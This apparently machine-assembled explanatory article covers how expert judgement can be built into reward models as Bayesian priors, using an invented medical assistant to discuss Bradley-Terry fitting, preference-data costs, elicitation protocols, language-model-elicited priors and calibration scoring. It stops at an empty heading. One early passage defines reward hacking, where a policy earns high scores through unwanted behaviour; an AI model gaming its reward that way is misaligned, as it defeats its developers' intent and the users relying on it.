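# Building Expert Judgement into Reward Models: When It Saves Preference Data and When It Locks In Bias

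## Reward models, preference data and expert priors

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's output or action by how good people judge it to be. Developers usually fit it to preference data (records of which of two outputs a person chose) rather than writing it by hand, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT.

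Collecting people's choices between pairs of outputs is slow and expensive, and experts often already know a good deal about what makes an output good. A team can build that knowledge into the reward model from the start, as an expert prior, and so need fewer choices. But if the experts are wrong and the team has given their opinion enough weight, the choices it then collects may be too few to correct the error.

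### Fitting a reward model to choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy.

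Learning a reward from choices is practical because saying which of two answers is better is far easier than writing a reward formula. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a hand-written reward requires someone to turn a vague aim into an exact formula, and that a poor formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores through behaviour nobody wanted.

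To get from choices to numbers, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same question, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When the two rewards are equal, the person has a 50% chance of picking either answer. A reward gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or a 73% chance that the person picks the better answer, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Under this model, people sometimes pick the worse answer, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close.

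Developers fit the reward model by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair of answers, they compute a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training lowers the average loss. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

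The fitted function has known weaknesses. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, since it only had to beat the other answer. Yu and colleagues add that the Bradley-Terry model may not match how people really choose, and they review alternatives, including one in which people's choices depend on how far behaviour falls short of the best available. The last training step doesn't correct these faults. It moves the policy towards whatever the function scores highly, so errors in the reward carry over into behaviour. For this reason, developers usually limit how far the policy may drift from its starting point.

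### A reward with three weights

Consider an invented assistant that answers patients' medical questions. Its developers score each answer on three features, or measurable properties, and add up the results:

r(answer) = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × brevity.

Each weight is how much the reward changes when its feature rises by one unit. The reward models behind large language models are neural networks without such readable weights, but the linear form is still used. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had language models write the features for tasks such as setting pandemic lockdown rules and dosing insulin, then learned the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes. Some of their experiments used the Bradley-Terry model for this step.

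A single choice carries little information about the weights. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) puts it at one bit, since the choice shows only whether A beat B or B beat A. The label also omits the reason for the choice, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) stresses. If a patient picks an answer that is both shorter and more accurate than its rival, nobody can tell from the label which quality decided the choice. And if most of the chosen answers in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, fitting can raise the reward for detail and politeness even on questions where neither matters. To estimate the three weights separately, developers need many pairs in which the features vary in different combinations.

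### What the choices cost

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided an earlier crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by that project's 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, but its annotators labelled only 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week and the work took about nine months. Lambert describes a commercial contract of roughly $500,000 as small, and warns buyers to expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

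The problem is worse for medical answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for evaluating medical advice, but acknowledges that crowdsourcing is often the only feasible way to collect preferences on a large scale. Patients can say which answer they prefer, but many can't tell whether the dose in it is right. Physicians can, but few teams could afford to have them compare ten thousand pairs of answers. Having the same physicians spend an afternoon stating what they already know seems like much better value.

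A language model can label pairs more cheaply than people can. Banerjee and colleagues put the full cost of generating and labelling a pair this way at one to two cents. In their experiments, human data never outperformed machine-labelled data at the same cost. On a helpfulness task it became competitive only at $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, and on summarisation it had not caught up even then. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training and only 20% of the time after training on 230 human pairs. These sample sizes do not carry over to a reward with three weights, because the experiments tuned whole language models, and neither task tested medical judgement. Still, the comparison narrows the case for an expert prior, which is strongest where somebody would have to consult experts anyway to check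 the machine's labels.

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (2021), a review of formal expert elicitation, Hanea, Hemming and Nane argue that expert judgement should not replace empirical data, and that teams should turn to it only when other data are insufficient or inappropriate and the chances of getting more are limited. This advice allows for a prior that saves some comparisons, but not one so strong that the comparisons no longer matter.

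### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics provides a standard way to combine what experts believe with what people choose. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights that describes what the team believes before it looks at the choices. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded choices for any given set of weights, and here the Bradley-Terry model supplies it. The posterior is the belief that results from updating the prior on the choices. For a linear reward,

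p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × ∏ᵢ σ(w · (φ(chosenᵢ) − φ(rejectedᵢ))).

In this formula, w is the list of weights, D is the preference data, φ lists an answer's features, and ∏ multiplies over all the pairs. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling to make the probabilities add up to one. Weights that the experts think plausible start with a higher probability, and each choice then shifts probability towards the weights that made it more likely.

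Robotics researchers have used this scheme for years, often without including expert opinion. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts from a uniform prior, which treats all weights in the search range as equally plausible. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) also uses an uninformative prior in its experiments, but notes that the prior could include domain knowledge. The software library *APReL* (2021) builds the prior from demonstrations, in which a person shows the desired behaviour, and cites a proof that the optimal order is demonstrations first, then comparisons. Because that proof concerns demonstrations, it only indirectly supports starting with experts' stated opinions. A distribution over weights is one of several places where a team can include such opinions.

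Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) limits the overall size of the weights in its prior. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, larger weights make choices more predictable, so an expert who specifies a weight is also making a claim about how consistently people choose.

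Suppose the developers of the hypothetical medical assistant consult physicians who consider brevity irrelevant. The physicians put its weight at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 (all figures here are invented). This means they are about 95% sure that patients shown two answers that differ only by one unit of brevity would pick the shorter one between 45% and 55% of the time. The patients actually pick it 73% of the time, which implies a weight of 1, ten standard deviations from the physicians' best guess.

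### Facts and values

Whether the physicians have made a mistake depends on what kind of claim they were making. Hanea and colleagues separate matters of fact, on which analysts question subject experts, from matters of value, which belong to decision makers and stakeholders. They also want structured elicitation to cover only questions whose answers someone could in principle verify. "This dose is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys" meets that standard. An analyst can restate it as the number of patients harmed out of a hundred, in line with the advice in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* to ask for quantities that experts might observe directly. But no record could prove a physician wrong for saying "Safety matters more than brevity", so an analyst can't score physicians on that claim.

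The distinction affects whom to ask as well as how to check their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts annotators who supply evidence about facts with annotators who have some authority to decide how a system should behave; a third category simply stands in for the designers. Developers should choose the first group for their expertise, and can reasonably test whether they agree with one another. The second group's authority comes from representing the population, so they should be selected almost at random, and low agreement among them is not a sign of poor work. A panel of physicians has a much stronger claim to be heard on doses than to decide how much a patient's reading time is worth.

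Many statements fall between factual claims and value judgements. "Patients don't mind long answers" is a factual claim about what other people value, so a team can check it by asking patients. Physicians may have little basis for judging it, because they seldom watch their patients read. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* warns that on some topics no expert knows enough to make an informed prediction.

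The physicians' zero for brevity is a claim of this in-between sort. Because the developers want the brevity weight to reflect what patients prefer, the zero is a factual error. Brevity is therefore a blind spot, a feature that matters to the true reward but that the experts judged unimportant. If the physicians had meant that patients ought not to care about length, the patients' choices could not have proved them wrong, and the developers would have had to decide whose view should count. *Whose Judgement?* treats that as a question every such analysis has to face, with answers that vary by context. The patients' figure is not a neutral measurement either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people produces a single score that depends partly on whom the team sampled and how it fitted the model. A different group of patients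 might have produced a weight of 0.6.

### Entrenched bias

An entrenched bias is an error from the prior that remains after the team has used all the preference data it will collect. The definition depends on the amount of data because a wrong prior that determines the outcome in a small project can be harmless in a large one.

The brevity weight is an example. Suppose every pair differs only by one unit of brevity, patients pick the shorter answer 73% of the time, and the physicians' prior is a normal distribution. After 100 pairs, the most probable weight under the posterior is only about 0.18. More pairs of the same kind correct it slowly, to 0.68 after 1,000 pairs and 0.95 after 10,000, which would cost $13,000 at the lower of Banerjee and colleagues' rates. Without the prior, the first 100 pairs would have given an estimate near 1, give or take 0.2. A team that stops at 100 pairs therefore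 gets a worse estimate by using the physicians' prior, and its policy will write answers that are too long because the reward favors completeness and barely penalizes length.

More preference pairs cannot correct some errors. If the physicians' confidence persuades the developers to drop brevity from the formula, its weight stays at zero however many patients choose the shorter answer. Even if brevity stays in the formula, when every shorter answer in the collection is also less complete by the same amount, the choices reveal only the difference between the two weights, and the prior alone determines how large each one is. Statisticians call a reward identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that preference data often would not,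 because different reward functions can produce exactly the same preferences. This is harmless when all of those functions lead to the same behaviour, as when they differ only by a constant. Here it causes harm once the policy learns to write answers that are both short and complete, because their value depends on the two weights separately, which the collected choices cannot determine. To separate the two weights, the developers would need pairs in which brevity and completeness vary independently.

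## Asking the experts: people, questions and protocol

The physicians gave zero for brevity in answer to a question, and the developers might have started from a better number if they had worded the question differently or asked other people. Structured expert elicitation is the standard way to get such numbers. An analyst follows a protocol written in advance to turn what experts know about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution.

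In most protocols, the analyst defines the quantity, chooses and trains the experts, collects their private estimates, lets them react to one another, collects revised estimates and records the reasons. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, allows two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for the elicitation. It advises asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. A reward with three weights fits easily within that limit, but one with fifty features would need several sessions or panels.

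### Turning a weight into a question

If an analyst asked a physician directly for the weight of brevity, the answer would be little better than a guess, because few people have ever thought about such a number. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against framing a question in terms that experts don't normally use. Even inverting a familiar ratio makes the question much harder to answer. A weight under the Bradley-Terry model is a difference in log-odds, which is even further from anything a physician sees in a clinic.

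It is easier to picture patients choosing between two answers. The analyst can show the expert a real pair and ask:

> Both answers are correct and cover the same points, but B is 100 words shorter. On average, how many out of every 100 patients who read both would choose B?

Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards converts the reply into a weight. If p is the stated share and d is the gap in the feature, then

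w = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d.

A reply of 73 gives ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 1 = 0.99, or a weight of about 1. If B had been two units shorter, the same reply would give a weight of 0.5. A reply of 50 gives a weight of zero.

Small changes to the wording can spoil the result. The two answers must match on everything except brevity, or the expert's reply will mix several weights. The words "on average" also matter, because an expert who pictures one particular group of 100 patients will add chance variation to the stated range. Even if exactly half of all patients prefer B, the count in such a group will often fall anywhere from 42 to 58.

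Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for counts because people misread them less often than percentages or probabilities, but the size of the group matters. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one diseased reef out of ten and can only give zero as a lower estimate. Very large groups cause trouble too. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, put ten test questions to three specialists in motor neurone disease. One specialist's answers differed notably from the others' only on the four questions that asked for a number of people out of 100,000.

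The question also has to be about the right people's choices. Few patients can check a dose, so the analyst could ask about physicians' choices when the feature is correctness. But physicians may choose more consistently than patients, which would make the correctness weight larger and put it on a slightly different scale from a brevity weight based on patients' choices.

A reply of 73 could mean that every patient leans towards the shorter answer, or that 73 patients always want it and 27 never do. Both convert to the same weight, so it is worth asking the expert which they meant.

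### Choosing the panel

The single best physician is hard to identify in advance. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, acknowledge that one person sometimes beats the group's average, but age, experience and the opinion of peers rarely show who that will be. They describe a varied group as the safer choice, with 5 to 12 people typically enough.

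Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, consider 8 to 15 experts workable and diversity more important than panel size. They had trouble assembling such a panel themselves. They sent out 43 invitations, then 67, then 81, but only six outside experts could attend a three-day workshop. Two of those dropped out late, and academic colleagues filled the remaining places.

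Diversity matters because errors cancel only when people make different ones. If all experts make errors of similar size, and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of an average of k experts is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) times that of one expert. Averaging ten experts with unrelated errors would therefore cut the error to 0.32 of its original size. Real experts are rarely so independent. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work in which 93% of the elicitation studies examined had correlations of 0.67 or higher. At 0.67, ten experts cut the error only to 0.84, and adding more experts with the same correlation would never bring it below 0.82.

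For a reward model, the most damaging error that experts can share is an omission. Physicians have similar training and see patients in similar settings, so they may all overlook brevity, and averaging their answers will not add it. The panel for the medical assistant therefore needs people who deal with the consequences of its answers: patients, relatives who care for them, and perhaps a nurse who hears what patients failed to understand.

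Before showing the panel any list of features, the analyst should ask an open question, such as "What would make a patient choose one of these answers over the other?" People who have just read "correctness, completeness, brevity" will tend to think within those three headings. The panel should also be free to change the questions, as Barons and Aspinall's experts did with several of theirs before answering. The list may still be incomplete, because people don't always know what drives their choices, but these steps give the panel a chance to name a missing feature while it is still easy to add.

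The people who know most about a subject often have a stake in it. Williams and colleagues consulted three specialists, two of whom had helped write the grant application for the trial their estimates were meant to inform. This may be unavoidable in a small field, but the analyst should at least ask about such interests and record them. An obvious example is a physician paid by the assistant's developer.

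### Training and private estimates

Before asking the real questions, the analyst explains what a percentile is and has the experts practise on a problem with a known answer. Training also covers common mistakes. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) describe how people overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind and stay too close to the first number they think of. A physician who remembers one angry complaint about a missing side effect may overestimate how many patients want long answers. Hemming and colleagues suggest in their IDEA guide that analysts hold back background data until the experts have made an initial estimate, to avoid planting a first number.

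Each expert then answers alone. A prior needs a width as well as a best guess, so the usual format asks for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which are the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Because a larger share always means a larger weight, the analyst can convert each percentile to a weight separately.

Suppose a patient on the panel replies 60, 73 and 83 to the question about brevity. These convert to weights of 0.41, 0.99 and 1.59. In a normal distribution the outer two percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, so the standard deviation is (1.59 − 0.41) / (2 × 1.645), or 0.36. The physicians reply 46, 50 and 54, which convert to weights of −0.16, 0 and 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This is the prior that held the brevity weight at 0.18 after 100 pairs. When the weights are unevenly spaced, a normal distribution fits poorly.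 *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software that fits six kinds of distribution to an expert's stated percentiles.

Replies close to 0 or 100 need care. A share of 99% gives a weight of 4.6 and a share of 99.9% gives 6.9, although few experts could tell the two shares apart. A reply of 100 gives an infinite weight. Hanea and Nane report that analysts usually adjust such answers by adding or subtracting a number such as 10⁻⁸. This is harmless in many applications, but here a share of 1 − 10⁻⁸ would give a weight of about 18, enough to outweigh every other feature. It is better to choose pairs on which the experts expect patients to disagree.

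Some experts struggle with percentiles however well the analyst explains them. The four-step format instead asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this format produces less overconfident ranges than asking for fixed percentiles. The expert's stated confidence can greatly affect the reward. If the physicians were only 60% sure of their range from 46 to 54, the standard deviation would be 0.19 instead of 0.1, and the same 100 pairs would raise the brevity weight to about 0.44.

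The analyst can also check whether an expert's answers are consistent. If one expert's replies imply a weight of 1 for brevity and 1.5 for completeness, about 38% of patients should choose an answer that is one unit shorter over one that is one unit more complete. An expert who finds this figure absurd needs to revise one of the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues made a similar check in their trial by showing each specialist a proportion implied by that specialist's other answers.

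### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The main protocols, Delphi, SHELF and IDEA, differ in what happens after experts give their first private estimates. The RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s. SHELF is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, and IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

| Step | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Each expert answers alone and gives reasons | Each expert answers alone, with a facilitator's help | Each expert answers alone |
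| Feedback | An anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons | The distributions fitted to each expert's answers | Each expert's estimates next to the others' |
| Discussion | None | Led by a facilitator, usually in one room | Led by a facilitator, in a room or remotely |
| Final estimate | Each expert revises alone, over one or more further rounds | The group settles on one distribution | Each expert revises alone, once |
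| Result | The last round's answers, usually combined by a formula | The group's distribution | The final answers, combined by a formula |

Delphi keeps estimates anonymous, so nobody knows which one came from the head of department. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's use in that field, names reduced social pressure as a major strength. But Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, examined a two-round study of ransomware risk and found that the human experts moved towards the panel's average in the second round, though they seldom mentioned it in their written reasons. Some may have learned from the summary, and others may just have disliked standing out.

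Stopping rules can add to this pressure. Soares and colleagues found definitions of consensus that ranged from 51% to 80% agreement, and if a team keeps running rounds until it reaches such a figure, experts may agree only because they are tired. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this by fixing the number of rounds and combining the final answers, whether or not they agree. Delphi's other weakness is that experts can't question one another, so anyone who misreads a question may never find out.

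In SHELF the experts do talk to each other, and they must settle on a single distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would conclude after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts can do this without giving up their own views. This helps, but it does not remove the pressures of a meeting, among which Hanea and Nane list dominant personalities, stubborn ones, and halo effects, in which a person's general reputation lends weight to everything they say.

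Williams and colleagues give some evidence that the discussion is worth having. They scored answers to ten test questions, with lower scores for putting more probability on the true answer. The group's SHELF distributions scored 34.9, a simple average of the private answers scored 37.3, and the individual specialists scored between 40.2 and 48.5. However, the specialists had already answered the same questions alone, so the SHELF distributions came from a second attempt and the average came from the first. The group's distributions were also narrower, which could mean that the specialists had learned from each other or that agreement had made them overconfident. With three specialists and ten questions, the result is encouraging at best.

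IDEA keeps the discussion but doesn't require agreement. Hemming and colleagues say the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning. Everyone then gives a final estimate in private. Hemming and colleagues cite results from a forecasting tournament, which a US intelligence research agency started in 2011, where adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. A confident speaker can still sway the others, but anyone who is unconvinced can give a different number without having to defend it.

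For the medical assistant, the biggest social problem is the gap in status between physicians and patients. A patient may well hesitate to tell a room of consultants that they are wrong about what patients want to read. Under SHELF, that patient would have to help agree on one distribution in front of everyone. IDEA seems a better fit, because the patient can explain the objection and then answer privately. Delphi would be better if even explaining the objection seemed too much to ask of the patient. Direct evidence for preferring one protocol is thin, partly because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the same group can't go through Delphi and SHELF at once.

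Whatever the protocol, somebody should record why each expert gave each number. Suppose a physician explains a reply of 50 with "patients need the full picture". That sounds like a view of what patients ought to want, so the analyst can go back and ask the physician what patients would actually choose. In practice, teams often skip this step. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the UK's health service. Of these, 23 used some form of expert elicitation, but only four gave specific details of the method. Regulators are starting to ask for more. Penn notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, in its 2026 draft guidance, calls on trial sponsors to show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable priors.

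### Language models in place of experts

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, had models play a specialist and state a probability distribution, sometimes with instructions to follow SHELF. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, elicited priors less directly, by feeding a model's answers back to it over many rounds until they settled into a stable distribution. The priors they drew from GPT-4 broadly resembled people's.

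In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) used a language model's priors to reduce the number of labels needed. They used 100 versions of a prompt to ask it for a mean and standard deviation for each weight in a linear model, then mixed the 100 replies into one prior. One of their tests used private data on urinary tract infections among people with dementia, which the language models could not have memorised. With the elicited prior, about 15 labels matched the best accuracy that an uninformative prior reached 220 days later in the study. The developers of the medical assistant hope to get a very similar benefit from their physicians.

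The saving depends on the baseline, however. Capstick and colleagues used a fixed, uninformative prior. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, used a baseline that is harder to beat, with priors centred on zero and a width determined by the data. On 18 outside problems with 20 data points each, the language model's prior reduced prediction error on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It increased the error on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the rest. Two of those four were artificial datasets with misleading descriptions. A small, cheap model supplied all 18 priors, so a stronger one might do better. Even so, a developer who can't tell in advance whether the prior will help risks increasing the error.

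Zou and Liu also examined the models' errors. On three problems built from physical and economic formulas that the prompt did not state, the model gave every relevant feature a weight with the right sign and every irrelevant feature a weight of zero, but it got the sizes wrong. On real data, much of the error came from describing how a feature relates to the outcome on its own, rather than with the other features held fixed. Longer medical answers are usually more complete, so a model that makes this mistake could conclude that patients dislike short answers when they actually dislike missing information. The paired question shown earlier is designed to prevent this mistake in people, but Zou and Liu found that changing the prompt did not fix it in language models.

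Asking the model again doesn't help much either. Errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and models from different companies, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. By the formula for a panel's error, averaging 20 experts whose errors correlate at 0.95 would reduce the error by only about 2%. Giving the model different characters to play adds little. When Lorenz and Fritz ran panels of invented specialists on the ransomware questions, two characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points.

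These panels produced good central estimates. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' rates. With the two strongest models, predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. On a separate set of questions, GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of one human panel on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) also found that a simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average. But the simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the humans did and expressed uncertainty less consistently.

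The stated ranges are the weakest part. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models by asking for 95% ranges on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning effort did not consistently improve them. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. Hobor and colleagues were able to correct the ranges by checking some of the answers against known values and widening the rest to match. A developer who uses a model's range without such a correction will build in a prior that is far too strong.

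Language models look more useful for assisting a panel than for replacing it. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) rated human specialists as the most valid source of estimates but also the scarcest. They suggested that specialists could state what they know in plain language, which a model would then turn into numbers. Capstick and colleagues tried this with three sentences about infection risk, but accuracy improved only slightly because the model had already learned the pattern. The gain can be much larger when the model has little knowledge of the subject. In *HapBO* (2026), a study of methods for choosing which experiment to run next, a model's own prior did not help on a specialised neuroscience task. After one informative sentence from a human expert, the search needed less than half as many experiments to reach the same performance.

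A patient on the medical panel could likewise explain that people often read these answers on a phone in a waiting room. The model could turn that remark into a draft weight for brevity. The analyst could then convert the weight back into a share of patients and ask the patient whether that share sounds right.

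## Scoring how well calibrated the experts are

The narrower an expert's range, the more preference data it takes to shift the prior. The physicians said that between 46 and 54 of every 100 patients would choose the shorter answer, and the true figure was 73. If that was an isolated miss, the developers can still rely on the physicians' ranges for correctness and completeness. If their ranges are usually too narrow, all three weights could be wrong.

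An analyst can check how well calibrated experts are by asking them seed questions, whose answers only the analyst knows. If the experts are well calibrated, their 90% ranges will contain the true answer about nine times in ten.

### How often experts' ranges miss

In practice, experts' 90% ranges contain the truth far less than 90% of the time. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes work with the Australian Department of Defence, which needed to forecast losses of an aircraft that its forces had never flown. Nine experts answered 14 seed questions on matters such as human error, engineering faults and weather. The typical expert's 90% ranges contained the truth on only five of the 14, or 36%. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well, although nine people are too few to settle that. When the experts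 answered again after a group discussion, eight of the nine improved, typically capturing two or three more of the true values, but six still failed the usual statistical test of calibration.

Larger collections of studies show the same pattern. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the Classical Model, Roger Cooke's method for scoring experts and combining their answers. Fewer than a third of the experts passed the calibration test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom failed.

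*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested whether experts are better calibrated than novices. It put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. In a second experiment, both groups wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident.

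Developers who consult physicians can therefore expect more accurate best guesses than a layperson would give, but they have little reason to trust the physicians' ranges more. If errors follow a normal distribution, 90% ranges that contain the truth 36% of the time are about 3.5 times too narrow. A prior's strength is inversely proportional to the square of its width, so a prior built from such ranges would count for about 12 times as much data as it should.

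People may have a sensible reason for giving narrow ranges. They want an estimate to be informative as well as true, according to an essay Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote for the online forum LessWrong. "Between 1 million and 1 billion" is a safe answer for the population of the UK, but it helps nobody. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar point about a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 over one of $200,000 to $800,000, even though only the second contains the price. Narrow ranges do little harm in conversation, but an analyst who turns a range into a prior treats it as a literal statement of probability, and the experts need to know that before they answer.

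*Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that a lot of practice with immediate, clear feedback reduces overconfidence, but that people rarely get such feedback. Physicians often learn whether a treatment worked but seldom learn which of two explanations a patient would have preferred, so their ranges for brevity may deserve less trust than their ranges for doses. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a study of professional auditors whose 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, far better than most groups. The researchers had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, so the training may explain the result.

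### Choosing seed questions

Seed questions should resemble the questions the team wants answered. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the same field whose answers will be known soon after the elicitation. Past results from the same field, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are reasonable substitutes. For the medical assistant, the analyst could ask the panel to forecast patients' choices on pairs that the developers are about to test. Colson and Cooke rule out almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because a seed question should test how well experts judge their own uncertainty.

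The format should match too, since skill at one task may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at stating percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. A physician who forecasts side effects accurately may also be poor at forecasting what patients choose. The panel for the medical assistant therefore needs one set of seeds about clinical outcomes and another about patients' choices.

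Seed questions about patients' choices can be expensive. If 100 patients compare a pair of answers, the share choosing the shorter one is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, which is too imprecise to check a range as narrow as 46 to 54 percent. With 400 patients the uncertainty falls to about five points, but 20 such questions would take 8,000 choices and cost $10,400 at $1.30 each. The developers could reuse those choices to fit the reward, but the same data would count twice, once in deciding which experts to trust and again in updating the prior. Taking seed questions from comparisons the developers ran for an earlier product is cheaper.

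The answers to the seed questions also have to stay hidden from the experts. Hemming and colleagues began their analysis with 20 participants and had to drop 11, who had either looked at the sources of the answers or already knew them. Some had mistaken the links in the questionnaire for background reading.

### The calibration score

The Classical Model's calibration score starts from the three percentiles that each expert states, the 5th, 50th and 95th. These divide the possible values into four bins. If the percentiles are right, the truth should fall in the four bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions actually fell and measures the mismatch:

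I(s, p) = Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

Here sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in bin k, pₖ is the share that should have fallen there, and an empty bin adds zero. I is called the relative information of s with respect to p. It is zero when the two match exactly and grows as they diverge. The test statistic is T = 2N × I, where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be larger than T. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Scores run from 0 to 1, and analysts commonly treat a score below 0.05 as a failure.

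Suppose a patient and a physician on the medical panel each answer 20 seed questions, with these invented results:

| Where the truth fell | Expected | Patient | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Calibration score** | | **0.62** | **0.006** |

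The patient's 90% ranges contained the truth 16 times out of 20, a little less often than they should have. This gives I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) = 0.044, T = 40 × 0.044 = 1.78 and a score of about 0.62, so luck could easily explain the shortfall. The physician's ranges contained the truth only 12 times, which gives I = 0.311, T = 12.4 and a score of about 0.006. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly only about six times in a thousand.

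The score treats a forecast that misses by one percentage point the same as one that misses by forty. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions except for four medians, yet one scored 0.83 and the other 0.39. They regard both as well calibrated and advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a question to fall in each tail. The chi-squared distribution is also a poor approximation with so few questions, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions.

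### The information score

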